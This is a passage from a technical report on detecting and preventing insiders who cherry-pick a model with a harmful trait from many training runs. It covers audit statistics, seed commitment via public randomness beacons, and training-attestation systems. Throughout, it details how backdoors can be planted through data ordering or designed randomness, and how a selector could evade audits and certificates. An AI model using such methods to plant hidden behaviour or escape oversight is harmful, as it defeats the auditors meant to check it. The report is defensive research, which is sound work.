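An auditor rarely knows which trait a selector wanted. Measuring more traits takes little extra work because the same reruns can be used for all of them, but each added trait is another chance for a false alarm. If the auditor measures 100 unrelated traits in 20 honest models, the released model will rank first on five of them on average.

To keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, the standard correction allows each of the 100 traits a risk of only 0.05 per cent, or 1 in 2,000. The released model's chance of ranking first on a trait by luck is that low only if there are about 2,000 models to compare, including the released one. At the prices used earlier for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, 1,999 reruns of post-training would cost about $28 million for Instruct and $386 million for Think, compared with about $270,000 and $3.7 million for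 19 reruns.

The larger test would also be less likely to catch the selector:

| Selector's candidates | One trait, 19 reruns | One of 100 traits, 1,999 reruns |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 0.1% |
| 30 | 61% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 84% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 33% |

These figures assume that the selector measures the trait perfectly and takes the most extreme candidate.

An auditor can check 100 traits with fewer models by putting all the scores on a common scale, finding each model's most unusual score, and checking whether the released model's is the most unusual of all. Each sibling also has 100 chances to produce an unusual score, so 20 models are enough to keep false alarms at 5 per cent. However, the test still rarely detects cherry-picking. If the traits are independent and equally variable, it would flag a selector with 30 candidates about 6 per cent of the time, barely more often than it would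 flag an honest developer. With 1,000 candidates, it would flag the selector about 37 per cent of the time.

Retesting the suspicious traits with new reruns can show that a high score was a measurement error, but it doesn't solve the problem, because even an honest model really will be unusual in some respects and further reruns will confirm it. Most of the ten odd agents among the 512 would have stayed odd however many new mazes the researchers tried. For the same reason, an auditor shouldn't look for quirks in the released model and then check whether its siblings share them, unless each sibling is searched just as thoroughly for its own quirks.

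A short list of traits chosen in advance is therefore far more useful than a long one. An auditor might choose five traits that would do serious harm, such as unusual willingness to help with sabotage, and decide how to test for them before seeing the model. With 99 reruns and the same correction, the chance of catching a selector with 30 candidates would be about 23 per cent. That is much better than 1.5 per cent, but the selector would still probably escape detection.

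### Allowing for honest selection

Honest choices among runs can distort the comparison. Suppose a company trains ten siblings and releases the one that users find most helpful. If more helpful models also tend to flatter more, the released model will probably rank high for flattery, although nobody intended that. If helpfulness and flattery are both normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, the released model would flatter more than all of 19 ordinary reruns about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for a model chosen at random.

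The auditor therefore has to repeat the choice as well as the training. Each comparison model should be picked from its own group of ten runs by the same selection rule. A test with 19 comparison models then needs 190 runs, which would cost about $2.7 million for Instruct's post-training. The auditor also needs an accurate account of the rule, because they can't repeat a choice that the developer describes only as "the best overall". If the selector wrote the rule, they may have picked a measure of quality that also favours the trait. The comparison models would then shift in the same direction, and the released model would look normal.

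A shared pretrained model can mislead the auditor. If the selector chose the pretraining checkpoint and the auditor repeats only post-training, all the reruns may have the trait, in which case the released model won't stand out.

The selector's own unreleased candidates would make a better comparison than fresh reruns. They already exist, and a model picked as the most extreme of 30 would always rank first among them, while an honest choice would rank first only one time in 30. Taking the fifth most extreme of 1,000 instead would hardly help the selector, because that model would still be in the top 0.5 per cent. With very few candidates, the ranking is weak evidence. Of the three runs of *ufakzeka-1* described earlier, the most helpful also had the most identity-gate failures, but that would happen by chance a third of the time.

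This comparison is unreliable if the selector controls the evidence, because they could delete some candidates or never record them. Fresh reruns take more compute and catch less, but they don't depend on what the selector kept.

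## Fixing the random seed before training

Once a selector has found a model with the trait, an audit is unlikely to expose the choice. A developer could instead try to prevent selection by pre-committing to the random seed, which means fixing it so that nobody can change it later unnoticed. By itself, pre-commitment does little against selection, because a selector can train many models with properly committed seeds and show only one. It works well against a trainer who designs the random numbers or lies about the training data.

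### Why the source of randomness is a security matter

Someone who controls the random choices in training can sometimes control what the model learns, even if the data are clean. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) gave image classifiers a backdoor using natural, correctly labelled images, changing only which images the model saw and in what order. In the best case, the models gave the attacker's chosen answer on 91 per cent of images that carried the trigger, compared with over 99 per cent when the researchers put the trigger into the training data itself. A different trigger, made of nine white lines, worked on only 34 per cent of images, compared with about 11 per cent for models without a backdoor. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers who want secure training must be able to show where their randomness came from.

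In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, for two simple kinds of classifier, a dishonest trainer can run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and still plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers. No efficient test can detect the backdoor, even if the tester has the weights, the training data and the random numbers. The proof assumes that certain problems are too hard to solve in a reasonable time. For one kind of classifier, these problems involve lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the other, they involve finding a hidden cluster in a random network. If the assumptions hold, verifying that training followed the recipe isn't enough to rule out a backdoor when the trainer supplied the randomness. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues left open whether the same is possible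 with other popular training methods.

A trainer who designs the random numbers can produce a behaviour that honest training would practically never produce, such as a response to one particular password. Selecting among $n$ honest runs, whose numbers all came from the generator, can make any outcome at most $n$ times as likely.

Designed numbers are also easier to rule out, because a developer can require that a public generator produce every random choice from a short seed. A 64-bit seed can produce at most about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ sets of starting weights. That is a tiny fraction of the possible sets for even a small network, so a designed set would almost certainly not match any seed. The dishonest trainer would then have to try one seed after another, as a selector does.

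Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that whoever checks the training could supply the random numbers, that the trainer could prove they were drawn correctly, or that a group of servers could generate them jointly. They warn that proving that the training was done correctly takes considerably more work than the training itself. They also say that such checks suit a trainer hired only for computing power, but a trainer hired for expertise is much harder to deal with. An insider who helps write the training recipe is closer to the hired expert.

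### How machine-learning software handles randomness

Common software often leaves the choice of seed to defaults or to the user. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) surveyed 13 frameworks and libraries and found no common policy on seeds. PyTorch usually takes its seed from the operating system's pool of unpredictable events, but on 32-bit Windows it uses the clock. JAX requires the user to supply a seed. Keras starts by default from a fixed string, "global_seed".

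Poor seeds are a particular problem for software that adds random noise to protect people's data. TensorFlow Federated uses the server's clock to seed some of this noise. An attacker who knows the server's start time to within ten seconds has to try only about ten million seeds to find the right one and subtract the noise. As far as Prabhu and colleagues know, none of the frameworks runs a full set of statistical tests on its random number generators.

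RNGGuard is a tool that scans a framework's code for functions that use random numbers and replaces insecure ones while the program runs. In this basic mode, it increased the time a small image classifier took for one pass through the data from 15 seconds to 22, an overhead of 47 per cent. When training added noise for privacy, the overhead was 16.5 per cent.

A second mode, which also tests the random numbers during training, is much slower. It raised the time for an ordinary pass to 132 seconds and made private training take about 7.5 times as long. Running the tests in parallel and checking only every tenth sequence of numbers cut a private pass to 108 seconds, about twice the 55 seconds it takes without protection.

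RNGGuard protects developers against careless defaults and outsiders who tamper with a software library. It can't stop a selector, because the random numbers in every honest run would pass its tests. When a program hasn't set up its own generator, RNGGuard supplies one with a fresh seed from the operating system. Privacy noise needs a seed like this, which is hard to predict. But to prevent selection, the developer has to remove the choice of seed and let an auditor recompute it. Keras's fixed text is better for preventing selection, since a selector who has to keep the default has no seed to choose.

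### Tying the seed to the training data

An auditor can recompute a seed if the developer derives it from something the auditor can see. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) derives the seed from the dataset, as part of a method for checking which data produced a model. The developer gives a trusted verifier a training transcript consisting of the data, code, settings, and checkpoints saved throughout the run.

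The transcript has to meet two conditions. The checkpoints must really come from training on the stated data, and the developer must be unable to find a different dataset that would lead to the same final weights through honest training. Choi and colleagues call the second condition uniqueness. A developer who could choose the randomness freely could easily violate it. For example, they could claim that training happened to start from weights very close to those of a finished model whose real data they want to hide.

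The method prevents this by computing the seed $s$ as

$$s = H\big(H(d_1) \circ H(d_2) \circ \dots \circ H(d_a) \circ s_{rand}\big)$$

where $d_1$ to $d_a$ are the items in the dataset, $\circ$ joins two pieces of data end to end, and $s_{rand}$ is a number that the developer picks. $H$ is a cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint that nobody can predict without computing it. One public generator turns the seed into the starting weights and another turns it into the order of the data. The last items in that order become the held-out data, so the developer can't choose those either.

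Changing a single character in one document changes the seed, and therefore the starting weights and data order. The developer can't control the result, so the only way to get a particular kind of order is by trial and error. The verifier recomputes the seed from the data and checks that the first checkpoint matches the starting weights that seed produces.

### The memorization check

Checking the data order is harder, because the verifier can't afford to repeat the whole run. Choi and colleagues use the fact that language models temporarily overfit to data they have just seen. They measure the memorization of an item $d$ by a checkpoint $W$ as

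$$\mathcal{M}(d, W) = \mathbb{E}_{d' \in D_v}\big[\mathcal{L}(d', W)\big] - \mathcal{L}(d, W)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's error on an item and $D_v$ is the held-out data. The main experiments used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 training steps. On average, memorization of each stretch of data was highest at the checkpoint that immediately followed it.

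The verifier can therefore sample items from the data supposedly used just before a checkpoint and measure how much the model's memorization of each one rose. If the stated order is true, clearly more than half of the sampled items should show a rise above the median for the training data, whereas only about half should if it is false.

This takes little compute. For each stretch, the verifier measures the error on 1 per cent of the items at two checkpoints, and on two further samples of the same size from the held-out data and the full training data. Each of these four measurements per hundred items takes about a third as much compute as training on an item, so the total is $4 \times 1\% \div 3$, or about 1.3 per cent of the compute used for the original training. The verifier needs more compute to retrain any stretch that looks suspicious.

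The tests exposed transcripts that joined two different runs, contained invented checkpoints or claimed data that the developer had skipped. However, the memorization check can't detect undeclared extra data, because the verifier doesn't know which items to test. Retraining a stretch revealed such additions in the experiments, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches would escape. The memorization check also shows which stretch an item belonged to, but not where in the stretch it appeared. This could matter because Shumailov and colleagues found that three to five specially chosen batches were usually enough to implant their backdoor.

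Later work confirms that the memorization check is weak on its own. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) found that it could not reliably detect added data. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) tried to change a language model's answers on 100 examples where its top two choices were nearly tied. They succeeded on 86 per cent, whether or not they had to pass a memorization check. They tested a reduced version of the method, a single memorization score over ten training steps with no retraining, so the result is evidence against the check but not against the full protocol.

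Retraining can also fail if the verifier is too lenient about small differences. When Su and colleagues compared only the overall distance between the stated weights and the retrained ones, the attack on the language model never succeeded if the verifier checked every step, but always did if the checks were 2,000 steps apart. A more detailed comparison of the gradients, which determine the direction and size of each update, stopped the attack in both cases.

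Both newer systems check individual training steps and limit the trainer's control over the start of the run. In *Training Witnesses*, the verifier has the model's full initial state. In *OVIG*, a client publishes the seeds and the data order before an outside company starts training. But when a developer trains its own model, it is both client and trainer, and the person choosing among runs may also write the client's instructions.

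### Two hundred properly seeded runs

Suppose a selector trains 200 models on the same data, each with a correctly derived seed, and hands over the transcript of one. That transcript accurately records the data, its starting weights match the seed, and retraining any part of the run reproduces the recorded result. If the trait appears in one run in 100, the selector has an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one model with it, the same chance as without any rule about seeds.

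Choi and colleagues deliberately allow repeated tries by including the number $s_{rand}$, so that a developer can "run multiple experiments with different seeds". It has 32 bits, which gives about 4.3 billion permitted seeds for each dataset, so a selector would run out of compute long before running out of seeds. Allowing repeated tries is reasonable for their purpose, because developers often need several runs and the method is meant to catch false claims about data. However, the selector can do all the training before revealing anything, because the seed ties the model to a dataset but doesn't show when it was trained.

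Fixing the seed doesn't fix the other training settings. Someone selecting among runs could keep the same seed and slightly change the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. This would give them another genuine run to choose from, with its own accurate transcript.

### Grinding

Cryptographers call this kind of repeated trying "grinding". *Taming Iterative Grinding Attacks on Blockchain Beacons* (Gaži, Quader and Russell, 2025) describes it as resampling a random outcome several times and picking the most desirable one. The paper studies random beacons, which publish random values that everyone can check and nobody should be able to predict. Blockchains use beacons to decide who adds the next block of transactions, so participants can make money by influencing the result.

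*Poster: RandGener* (2023) explains how several parties can produce a random value together. Each party picks a secret number and publishes a commitment to it, then all of them reveal their numbers and combine them. But the last party to reveal already knows everyone else's number, so they can work out the result before deciding whether to reveal their own. If the others would carry on without that number, the last party can in effect choose between two outcomes.

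Ethereum's random beacon has a similar problem. Nagy, Tapolcai and colleagues (2025) report that participants can manipulate it by withholding blocks, which changes the random value. A few such choices in a row can be very powerful. *RANDAO target slot attack analysis* calculates that colluders with 33 per cent of the validators, the participants who take turns adding blocks, could secure one chosen turn 99.5 per cent of the time. A selector who abandons a disappointing training run is acting much like a participant who withholds a block.

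Randomness beacons often use one round's output as the seed for the next, so an attacker can build up an advantage over many rounds. An insider who selects among runs at several stages of training can do the same. But this advantage can be limited, as Gaži and colleagues show for the beacon in the Ouroboros Praos protocol. They prove that it is secure against attackers who control up to about 12 per cent of the stake (the holdings that determine influence), however much computing power they have. Their proof bounds the number of alternative outcomes the attacker can reach. A developer would likewise need to limit the number of models from which an insider can choose.

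Another defence is to make each try require more computation. Cardano's *CIP 0161*, a proposal for the blockchain that uses Ouroboros Praos, would add a slow calculation that multiplies the computation needed for grinding by about ten billion. Training is already slow, and each try takes the selector a whole run. They would need much less computation if they could recognise a promising seed early and stop the other runs. The weight statistics in *PolyPythias* predicted final performance reliably only late in training, but some traits may be detectable sooner.

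### An example protocol

A developer could use these ideas to limit the number of seeds, as in the illustrative protocol below. No developer appears to have adopted this protocol, so the discussion of its strengths and weaknesses is based on reasoning rather than experiments.

1. The developer writes down the complete recipe, including the data, code, settings, any pretrained checkpoint, the number of training steps and the number of runs, $N$. It publishes a hash of this document, $R$, together with $N$ in a dated public register.
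2. At a later time named in the document, an independent beacon publishes a random value, $B$.
3. The developer trains run number $i$, for $i$ from 1 to $N$, with the seed

$$s_i = H(R \circ i \circ B)$$

4. Before release, an auditor reads the document, recomputes $R$ and the seeds, and checks the released model's transcript against them.

Including $R$ means any change to the recipe changes the seeds. The run number lets the developer train several siblings without choosing their seeds, and $B$ prevents anyone from computing the seeds before the developer has declared the recipe. Su and colleagues use a similar combination to decide which parts of a company's finished training run to check. They hash the company's commitment to the run together with a later public value, so the company can't prepare only those parts.

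Suppose a selector secretly trains 200 models in May and finds one with the trait. The developer declares the recipe on 1 June with $N = 3$, and the beacon publishes its value on 8 June. The three official seeds are unrelated to the May runs, so the selector can't pass off the May model as an official run. If the trait appears in one run in 100, there is about a 3 per cent chance that at least one official run has it.

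Without the public value, the selector could have written 200 versions of the recipe that differed by a comma, computed the seed for each, trained a model with each in private and declared only the version that produced the trait.

The beacon probably doesn't have to be completely resistant to manipulation. Landis and Bonneau (2025), in *Randomness beacons from financial data in the presence of an active attacker*, estimate that an attacker would need billions of dollars in capital, and would lose millions in trading, to manipulate a random value based on the stock prices of 100 large American companies. A selector would usually have little reason to try, because they can't tell which random value would give them the trait without training a model for each one, and a beacon can publish its value long before they could finish. The exception would be a trait they could predict from the seed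 alone.

### What the selector could still do

The protocol controls the seeds, but the selector may have other ways to get more candidates. These are the chances of finding a trait that appears in one run in 100:

| What the selector can choose from | Candidates | Chance that at least one has the trait |
|---|---|---|
| One declared run | 1 | 1% |
| Three declared runs | 3 | 3% |
| Three declared runs for each of 20 similar recipes | 60 | 45% |
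| 200 runs with no limit on seeds | 200 | 87% |

Small changes to the recipe can undo much of the benefit. A selector could register 20 nearly identical recipes before the beacon publishes its value and train three models from each. The hashes would look unrelated, even if the documents differed only in a code comment. Developers often change their recipes for good reasons, so 20 entries might not seem suspicious. The auditor would need to see the documents behind all the developer's entries, not just the one for the released model. A developer could also allow only one open declaration at a time. With a weekly public value, the selector would then need at least 20 weeks to collect 60 candidates.

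The recipe must also be complete, because after seeing the public value, the selector can still vary anything the recipe leaves out. If the recipe gives only a range for the learning rate, every value in that range gives another candidate run with the same seed.

Abandoned runs are harder to deal with, because training sometimes fails for innocent reasons. A selector who doesn't like the first model could blame a hardware fault and move on to the second. They could also cancel the project, declare a slightly different recipe and start again with new seeds. A sensible rule would be to restart a failed run with the same seed or resume it from the last checkpoint, and never to replace it with a run that uses a different seed.

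Fixed seeds let the auditor repeat an abandoned run and see roughly what the developer discarded. At the prices used earlier for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, repeating post-training would cost about $14,000 for Instruct and $193,000 for Think. If the repeated run finished successfully, that wouldn't prove the selector lied about why the original was abandoned, because a hardware fault may not happen twice. But the auditor could test the repeated model for harmful traits and check whether the developer had a good reason to prefer the released one. This only works for declared runs, and finding undeclared ones requires separate records of how the company used its computers.

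The developer can also still choose among checkpoints, since a seed doesn't determine when training stops. The GPT-2 run in Choi and colleagues' experiment had 18 saved checkpoints, all with the same seed and consistent with the transcript. They offer much less choice than 18 separate runs, but some traits change quickly within a single run, as alignment did in Schreiber and Goldstein's DeepSeek-V3.1. The developer can remove this choice by fixing the number of steps in the declared recipe or by writing down a rule for picking the checkpoint.

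Because of hardware noise, two runs with the same seed and recipe generally end with slightly different weights, so a selector could repeat run 1 ten times and keep the version they liked best. Choi et al. and Su et al. measured this noise in weights and gradients but not in behaviour, so it isn't clear how useful these extra candidates would be. If small differences grow during training, the repeats could vary nearly as much as runs with different seeds.

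The auditor can't reject such repeats without also rejecting honest runs. In Su and colleagues' experiments, even a strict version of their test accepted more than 99.5 per cent of honest training steps across ten types of GPU. A good test has to accept honest steps, but this means all ten versions of run 1 would pass. Exact repetition would solve the problem and is possible if the developer records how the computer rounded each number. For one training task, Su and colleagues calculate that these records would take about 1,149 times as much storage as their method.

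These problems are probably worst in reinforcement learning. Choi and colleagues say their protocol doesn't apply to it, because the model generates its own training data, so nobody can hash the data in advance. The example protocol can still fix the seed, but a tiny numerical difference may change one of the model's attempts and therefore everything it learns afterwards. Many post-training branches use reinforcement learning, so a fixed seed may offer the least protection where a selector at a frontier company has the most candidates to choose from.

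Post-training also has several stages, which could bring back the weakness of beacons that feed one round into the next. Suppose each stage took its seed from a hash of the previous stage's final checkpoint, with no new public value. Hardware noise alone would make that checkpoint slightly different on each run, so the selector could repeat one stage to get a new seed for the next. To prevent this, the developer would have to publish a hash of the chosen checkpoint after each stage and wait for a new public value before starting the next one.

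## Certificates that a training run happened as declared

Fixing the seed helps only if an auditor can check that the released model came from the declared run. Several systems now aim to provide attestation, which is checkable evidence that a stated computation produced a stated result. Their certificates can reveal the use of undeclared training data or swapped weights. But a cherry-picked model would still get a valid certificate, because its run happened as declared.

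### How Training Witnesses records a run

Liu and Sharma designed Training Witnesses mainly so that researchers could trust each other's published results. A recording program runs beside the training code and writes a signed record of every update to the weights. Before training starts, it records a hash of the starting state, a hash of the code that performs each update, and a one-time number, or nonce, that identifies the attempt. It also measures the size of the update code, because someone could otherwise hide training data inside it. Each update then goes as follows:

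1. The program records a compact fingerprint of the current weights, hashes of the next batch of data, and a hash of the optimizer state (the running averages that help to set the size of each update).
2. The training code performs the update, and the program fingerprints the new weights and optimizer state.
3. The program computes a pseudo-random number from these records. In the main tests, this number picked out about 1 per cent of updates for checking.
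4. If the number picks this update, the program repeats it with the declared code and compares the results.
5. The program signs the record together with a hash of the previous one, then moves on to a new signing key.

The trainer has to commit to the result of an update before learning whether the program will check it, so they can't cheat only on unchecked updates. Because each record contains a hash of the previous one, nobody can remove or alter a record without breaking the chain. At the end, a verifier checks the chain, matches its first record to the starting weights and looks for the released model's fingerprint among the records.

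The data hashes cover each batch as a whole and every short stretch of text in it, so a verifier can check whether a run used a particular document.

The weight fingerprint must be quick to compute, since the program needs it at every update. The program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower random matrix and hashes the result. Weights can be altered without changing the fingerprint, but if the narrow matrix has $l$ columns, such a change must alter at least $l+1$ weights in every row it affects.

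### How strong the guarantee is

Liu and Sharma prove a limit on the chance that a false record passes. If at least $k$ of the recorded updates did not follow the declared procedure, then

$$\Pr[\text{verifier accepts}] \leq \bar{\varepsilon}^{\,k}, \qquad \bar{\varepsilon} \approx 1 - p\,\frac{g}{|\Theta|}$$

where $p$ is the share of updates checked, $|\Theta|$ is the number of weights in the model, and $g$ is the smallest number of weights that a change can touch without altering the fingerprint. The approximation leaves out the tiny chance that someone breaks the cryptography. Each invalid update is another chance to get caught, so the more someone cheats, the less likely they are to escape.

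Most tampering would change the fingerprint, and the program would then catch any invalid update it checked. The system is much better at catching sustained cheating than a brief intervention. If it checked 1 per cent of updates, it would miss all of 300 invalid updates about 5 per cent of the time, but it would miss all of five invalid updates about 95 per cent of the time.

The formula must also cover a trainer who makes changes that the fingerprint can't detect. In that case the check depends on comparing one randomly chosen weight, and the proven limit is almost useless for a large model. If the smallest hidden change affected 1,000 of 2 billion weights, the limit would fall to 5 per cent only after about 600 million invalid updates, far more than a training run contains.

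Experiments give better grounds for confidence. Liu and Sharma tried to make a model with 100 million parameters behave differently on chosen text while keeping its fingerprint and its ordinary behaviour unchanged. The fingerprint exposed all the altered models they report, and large changes on the chosen text also damaged ordinary behaviour. In separate tests, the system caught nearly all data tampering on the scale that earlier research had found effective for poisoning. But the tampering in these tests was spread evenly over the run, which makes it easier to catch than a few concentrated updates.

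Shumailov and colleagues planted a backdoor by reordering clean data, which wouldn't count as an invalid update. To detect the reordering, the verifier has to compare the data order recorded in the certificate with the order the declared seed should have produced.

The system's overhead is low enough for practical use. Liu and Sharma tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. At 2.02 billion parameters, it made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory. They measured this on two GPUs, so the overhead on a frontier cluster is still unknown.

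A bigger worry is that the recording program runs on the trainer's own machines, so the scheme depends on the trainer being unable to forge the program's signatures. The proof assumes a cryptographically secure way of showing that the program ran unaltered, but the working version relies on obfuscated code that is meant to be hard to reverse-engineer. Liu and Sharma did not commission a full security audit. They gave an AI agent eight hours to produce a false certificate, and it failed. This is only weak evidence that an insider with months to try and full control of the computers would also fail.

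The verifier must also have the complete starting state. For pretraining, this is a set of random weights, which the verifier could regenerate from a declared seed. For fine-tuning, it is an already trained model, and Liu and Sharma assume that the verifier would notice anything hidden in it. The auditing experiments described earlier suggest that this assumption is optimistic. A selector who had chosen among pretrained checkpoints could still get a valid certificate for the later fine-tuning, so a developer would need linked certificates for every stage.

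### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince an auditor that a computation was correct without revealing the data or weights. The auditor doesn't have to trust the developer's software or chips, but the proofs are extremely slow to produce. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) note that an earlier system called Kaizen needed about 15 minutes to prove one training update of VGG-11, an image classifier. In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) estimate that even the best proofs take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the work they prove.

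Liang and colleagues reduce the work required by proving much less. The developer commits to a finished model, the auditor chooses some test texts, and the developer then proves how the model scores on them. This shows nothing about how the developer made the model, despite the words "proof of training" in the paper's full title. It could help against a selector, because an outside auditor could test for a trait without seeing the weights. As in any audit, the auditor would need to know which trait to test for.

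*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a way to prove facts about a whole pretraining run. Before training, the developer would publish hashes of the training specification, the data and the starting weights. During training, it would publish hashes of intermediate results at every step. The auditor's devices would separately hash the traffic between the developer's machines. Without these devices, a developer could publish a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place.

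The auditor would then choose steps, and individual numbers within them, at random. For each chosen step, the developer would repeat the calculation and prove that the chosen numbers were correct and matched the published hashes. If 1 per cent of the numbers in a result were wrong, checking 4,605 of them would miss the error only about once in $10^{20}$ attempts. A single bad step would be much easier to miss, because an auditor who checked 1,000 steps of a 100,000-step run would have a 99 per cent chance of not checking that one.

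Proving one complete training step of a 405-billion-parameter model would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore suggest combining many small checks with a few complete ones, which would cost about $326,000 for a $100 million run. Most of the developer's overhead would come from making the GPUs' calculations exactly repeatable, which alone slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent.

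This is still a design. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working prototype to take about 36 months and list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the calculation that determines each update, in zero knowledge, because nobody has yet done so for a full language model in the arithmetic that GPUs use. The design also leaves out reinforcement learning for now, so even a finished first version would not cover many of the runs a frontier selector could choose from.

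### Repeating the run when someone objects

An optimistic scheme accepts the trainer's result unless someone challenges it. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), the challenger is an auditor who retrains the model. Both sides keep hashes of their checkpoints and use binary search to find the first checkpoint on which they disagree. A judge then has to repeat only the short stretch of training leading up to that checkpoint to see who is wrong.

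An auditor can verify a training run by repeating it only if two honest runs end with identical weights. Rounding differences between types of GPU usually prevent that, even when the seed and data order are the same. Srivastava and colleagues trained at a higher precision than the final model needed and rounded each intermediate result, which removed most of the differences. Sometimes the results from two GPUs still fell on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so the trainer logged which way it had rounded and the auditor copied those choices. The auditor needed only about 20 to 25 corrections per training step, and the final weights matched exactly across three types of GPU.

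Srivastava and colleagues recognise that a dishonest trainer who knows the auditor's type of GPU can find the $n$ places in the log where the auditor would accept either rounding. This allows $2^n$ different models, all of which would pass, and the trainer could pick one with a desired property. This comes closer to the cherry-picking scheme than anything else in the work on certificates. The trainer still has to train and test each variant, so the threat is less serious than the number $2^n$ makes it sound.

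Srivastava and colleagues also point out that rounding changes a model much less than shuffling its training data does. They argue that a client who would accept any random data order is therefore unlikely to object to a model chosen by its rounding. This is reassuring about rounding, but the argument relies on every random data order being acceptable, an assumption that someone choosing among sibling runs would exploit.

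In Verde, the client gives the same job to two or more providers. If their results differ, a referee narrows the dispute to one training step, then to one operation within it, such as a matrix multiplication, and recomputes that operation. A software library makes every GPU add numbers in the same order. If the client has fixed the starting weights, the data order and every other random choice, only one result is correct, so a provider has nothing to select from. But an insider at an AI developer may write the job themselves. They could order 200 jobs with different seeds and choose among the 200 correct results.

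Su and colleagues instead tolerate small hardware differences. A committee checks randomly chosen stretches of the run after the provider has committed to it, and a provider who fails loses a deposit. The penalty wouldn't deter a provider who cherry-picks among runs, because the chosen run follows the declared procedure.

### Secure hardware

A developer can also use a security chip to help certify a training run. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, a prototype by the non-profit Future of Life Institute and the company Mithril Security. AICert uses Trusted Platform Modules, security chips found in most servers. When the computer starts, the chip records hashes of the computer's basic software, which would reveal any change to that software. AICert then produces a certificate that ties the training code and data to the finished weights.

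Aguirre and Millet suggest that a verifier could use an AICert certificate to confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors. They acknowledge that the project does not yet address poisoned data. The certificate can show which dataset went into a run, but someone still has to inspect that dataset. AICert has had no outside audit, and nobody has tested how well it resists attack.

The verifier also has to trust the hardware. Srivastava and colleagues warn that clients of this kind of system lose all protection if an attacker extracts the secret signing key from even one GPU. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to verify AI computations and describes secure hardware as highly efficient but suitable only where people can make assumptions about its operator. Those assumptions are harder to justify when the suspect works for the operator.

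The systems differ greatly in how far their developers have tested them:

| System | What it checks | Largest test | Cost | Who or what the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training Witnesses | Updates followed the declared code and data | 2.02 billion parameters | Up to 19% more time | The recording program |
| zkLLMPoT | A fixed model's score on chosen texts | 13 billion parameters, main operations only | 131 seconds of proving | The cryptography |
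| June 2026 proposal | Sampled steps of a pretraining run | Not built; designed for 405 billion | Estimated 2–10% overhead | The cryptography and the network devices |
| Replay with a rounding log | Retraining gives identical weights | 117 million parameters | 20–40% more time, plus the auditor's run | At least one honest auditor |
| Verde | Providers agree, or a referee finds the error | 1 billion parameters | About 60% more time, and at least two runs | At least one honest provider |
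| OVIG (Su and colleagues) | Sampled stretches match within a tolerance | Post-training of Qwen3 and other models | 14.3% more computation | Most of a committee |
| AICert | The stated code and data produced the weights | Fine-tuning prototype | No figure given | The security chip and the computer's owner |

### A valid certificate for a cherry-picked run

Most of these systems check the claim that a particular procedure and dataset produced a particular model. If they work, they would make data poisoning and weight swaps much harder to hide. But the claim is also true of a model cherry-picked from several training runs.

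For example, the selector with 200 properly seeded runs could record them all with Training Witnesses and submit only the certificate for the run with the trait. The other 199 runs would have equally valid certificates, but the submitted certificate would not refer to those runs.

Liu and Sharma assume that the verifier registers one attempt for each nonce and treats an abandoned attempt as a failure. This stops a cheating trainer from repeating a run until the random checks happen to miss the cheating. It might also let the verifier count sibling runs, since 200 certified runs would need 200 nonces.

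However, the selector could train the 200 models with the recording program off, note the seed of the one they want, and repeat only that run with the program on. Liu and Sharma found that the beginning of a small training run was numerically identical with and without their system on the same hardware. If whole runs can be repeated this exactly, the selector would get the same model again with one extra run, and the verifier would see only one attempt.

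Work on hardware nondeterminism could also help someone cherry-picking among runs, because the methods that let an auditor reproduce a run let that person reproduce the run they prefer. Deriving the seed from a public value released later, as in the example protocol, would prevent this.

A limit on computation wouldn't necessarily help prevent cherry-picking either. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design could enforce a cap on a run's total computation during the run. But the cap applies to each declared run separately, so someone could do many runs that each stay below it and choose among them.

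Choosing among checkpoints is easier to detect than choosing among siblings, because such a certificate covers every step of the run. If a developer released the final version of Schreiber and Goldstein's DeepSeek model, for example, an auditor could repeat the run to step 8, confirm from the fingerprint that the checkpoint matched the original, and find that it was better aligned than the released version.

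Certificates would also make comparisons between siblings more reliable. The rank test described earlier assumes that the auditor's reruns use the same recipe as the released model. An auditor who found an unusual model without a certificate couldn't easily tell whether someone had selected it or trained it differently from its declared recipe. A certificate would leave selection and chance as the main explanations.

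Allen and colleagues say it is an open question which claims about training, including claims about its randomness, would be most useful and feasible to prove. To rule out cherry-picking, a developer would have to prove that a run was the only one, or one of a stated number. A certificate for a single run can't establish that, because the discarded runs could have taken place on any computer the selector had access to. The developer would need to account for all of its computing use.

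## Recording every run and controlling the choice

To rule out cherry-picking, a developer needs a complete list of its training runs and a rule that limits how anyone chooses among them. It needs both because a selector who can choose freely from a complete list of 200 runs can still cherry-pick, and a strict rule for choosing among three official runs fails if the selector can replace one of them with a model from a secret search.

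### Inspecting chips for evidence of training

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way for governments to check that nobody is using large numbers of AI chips for a forbidden training run:

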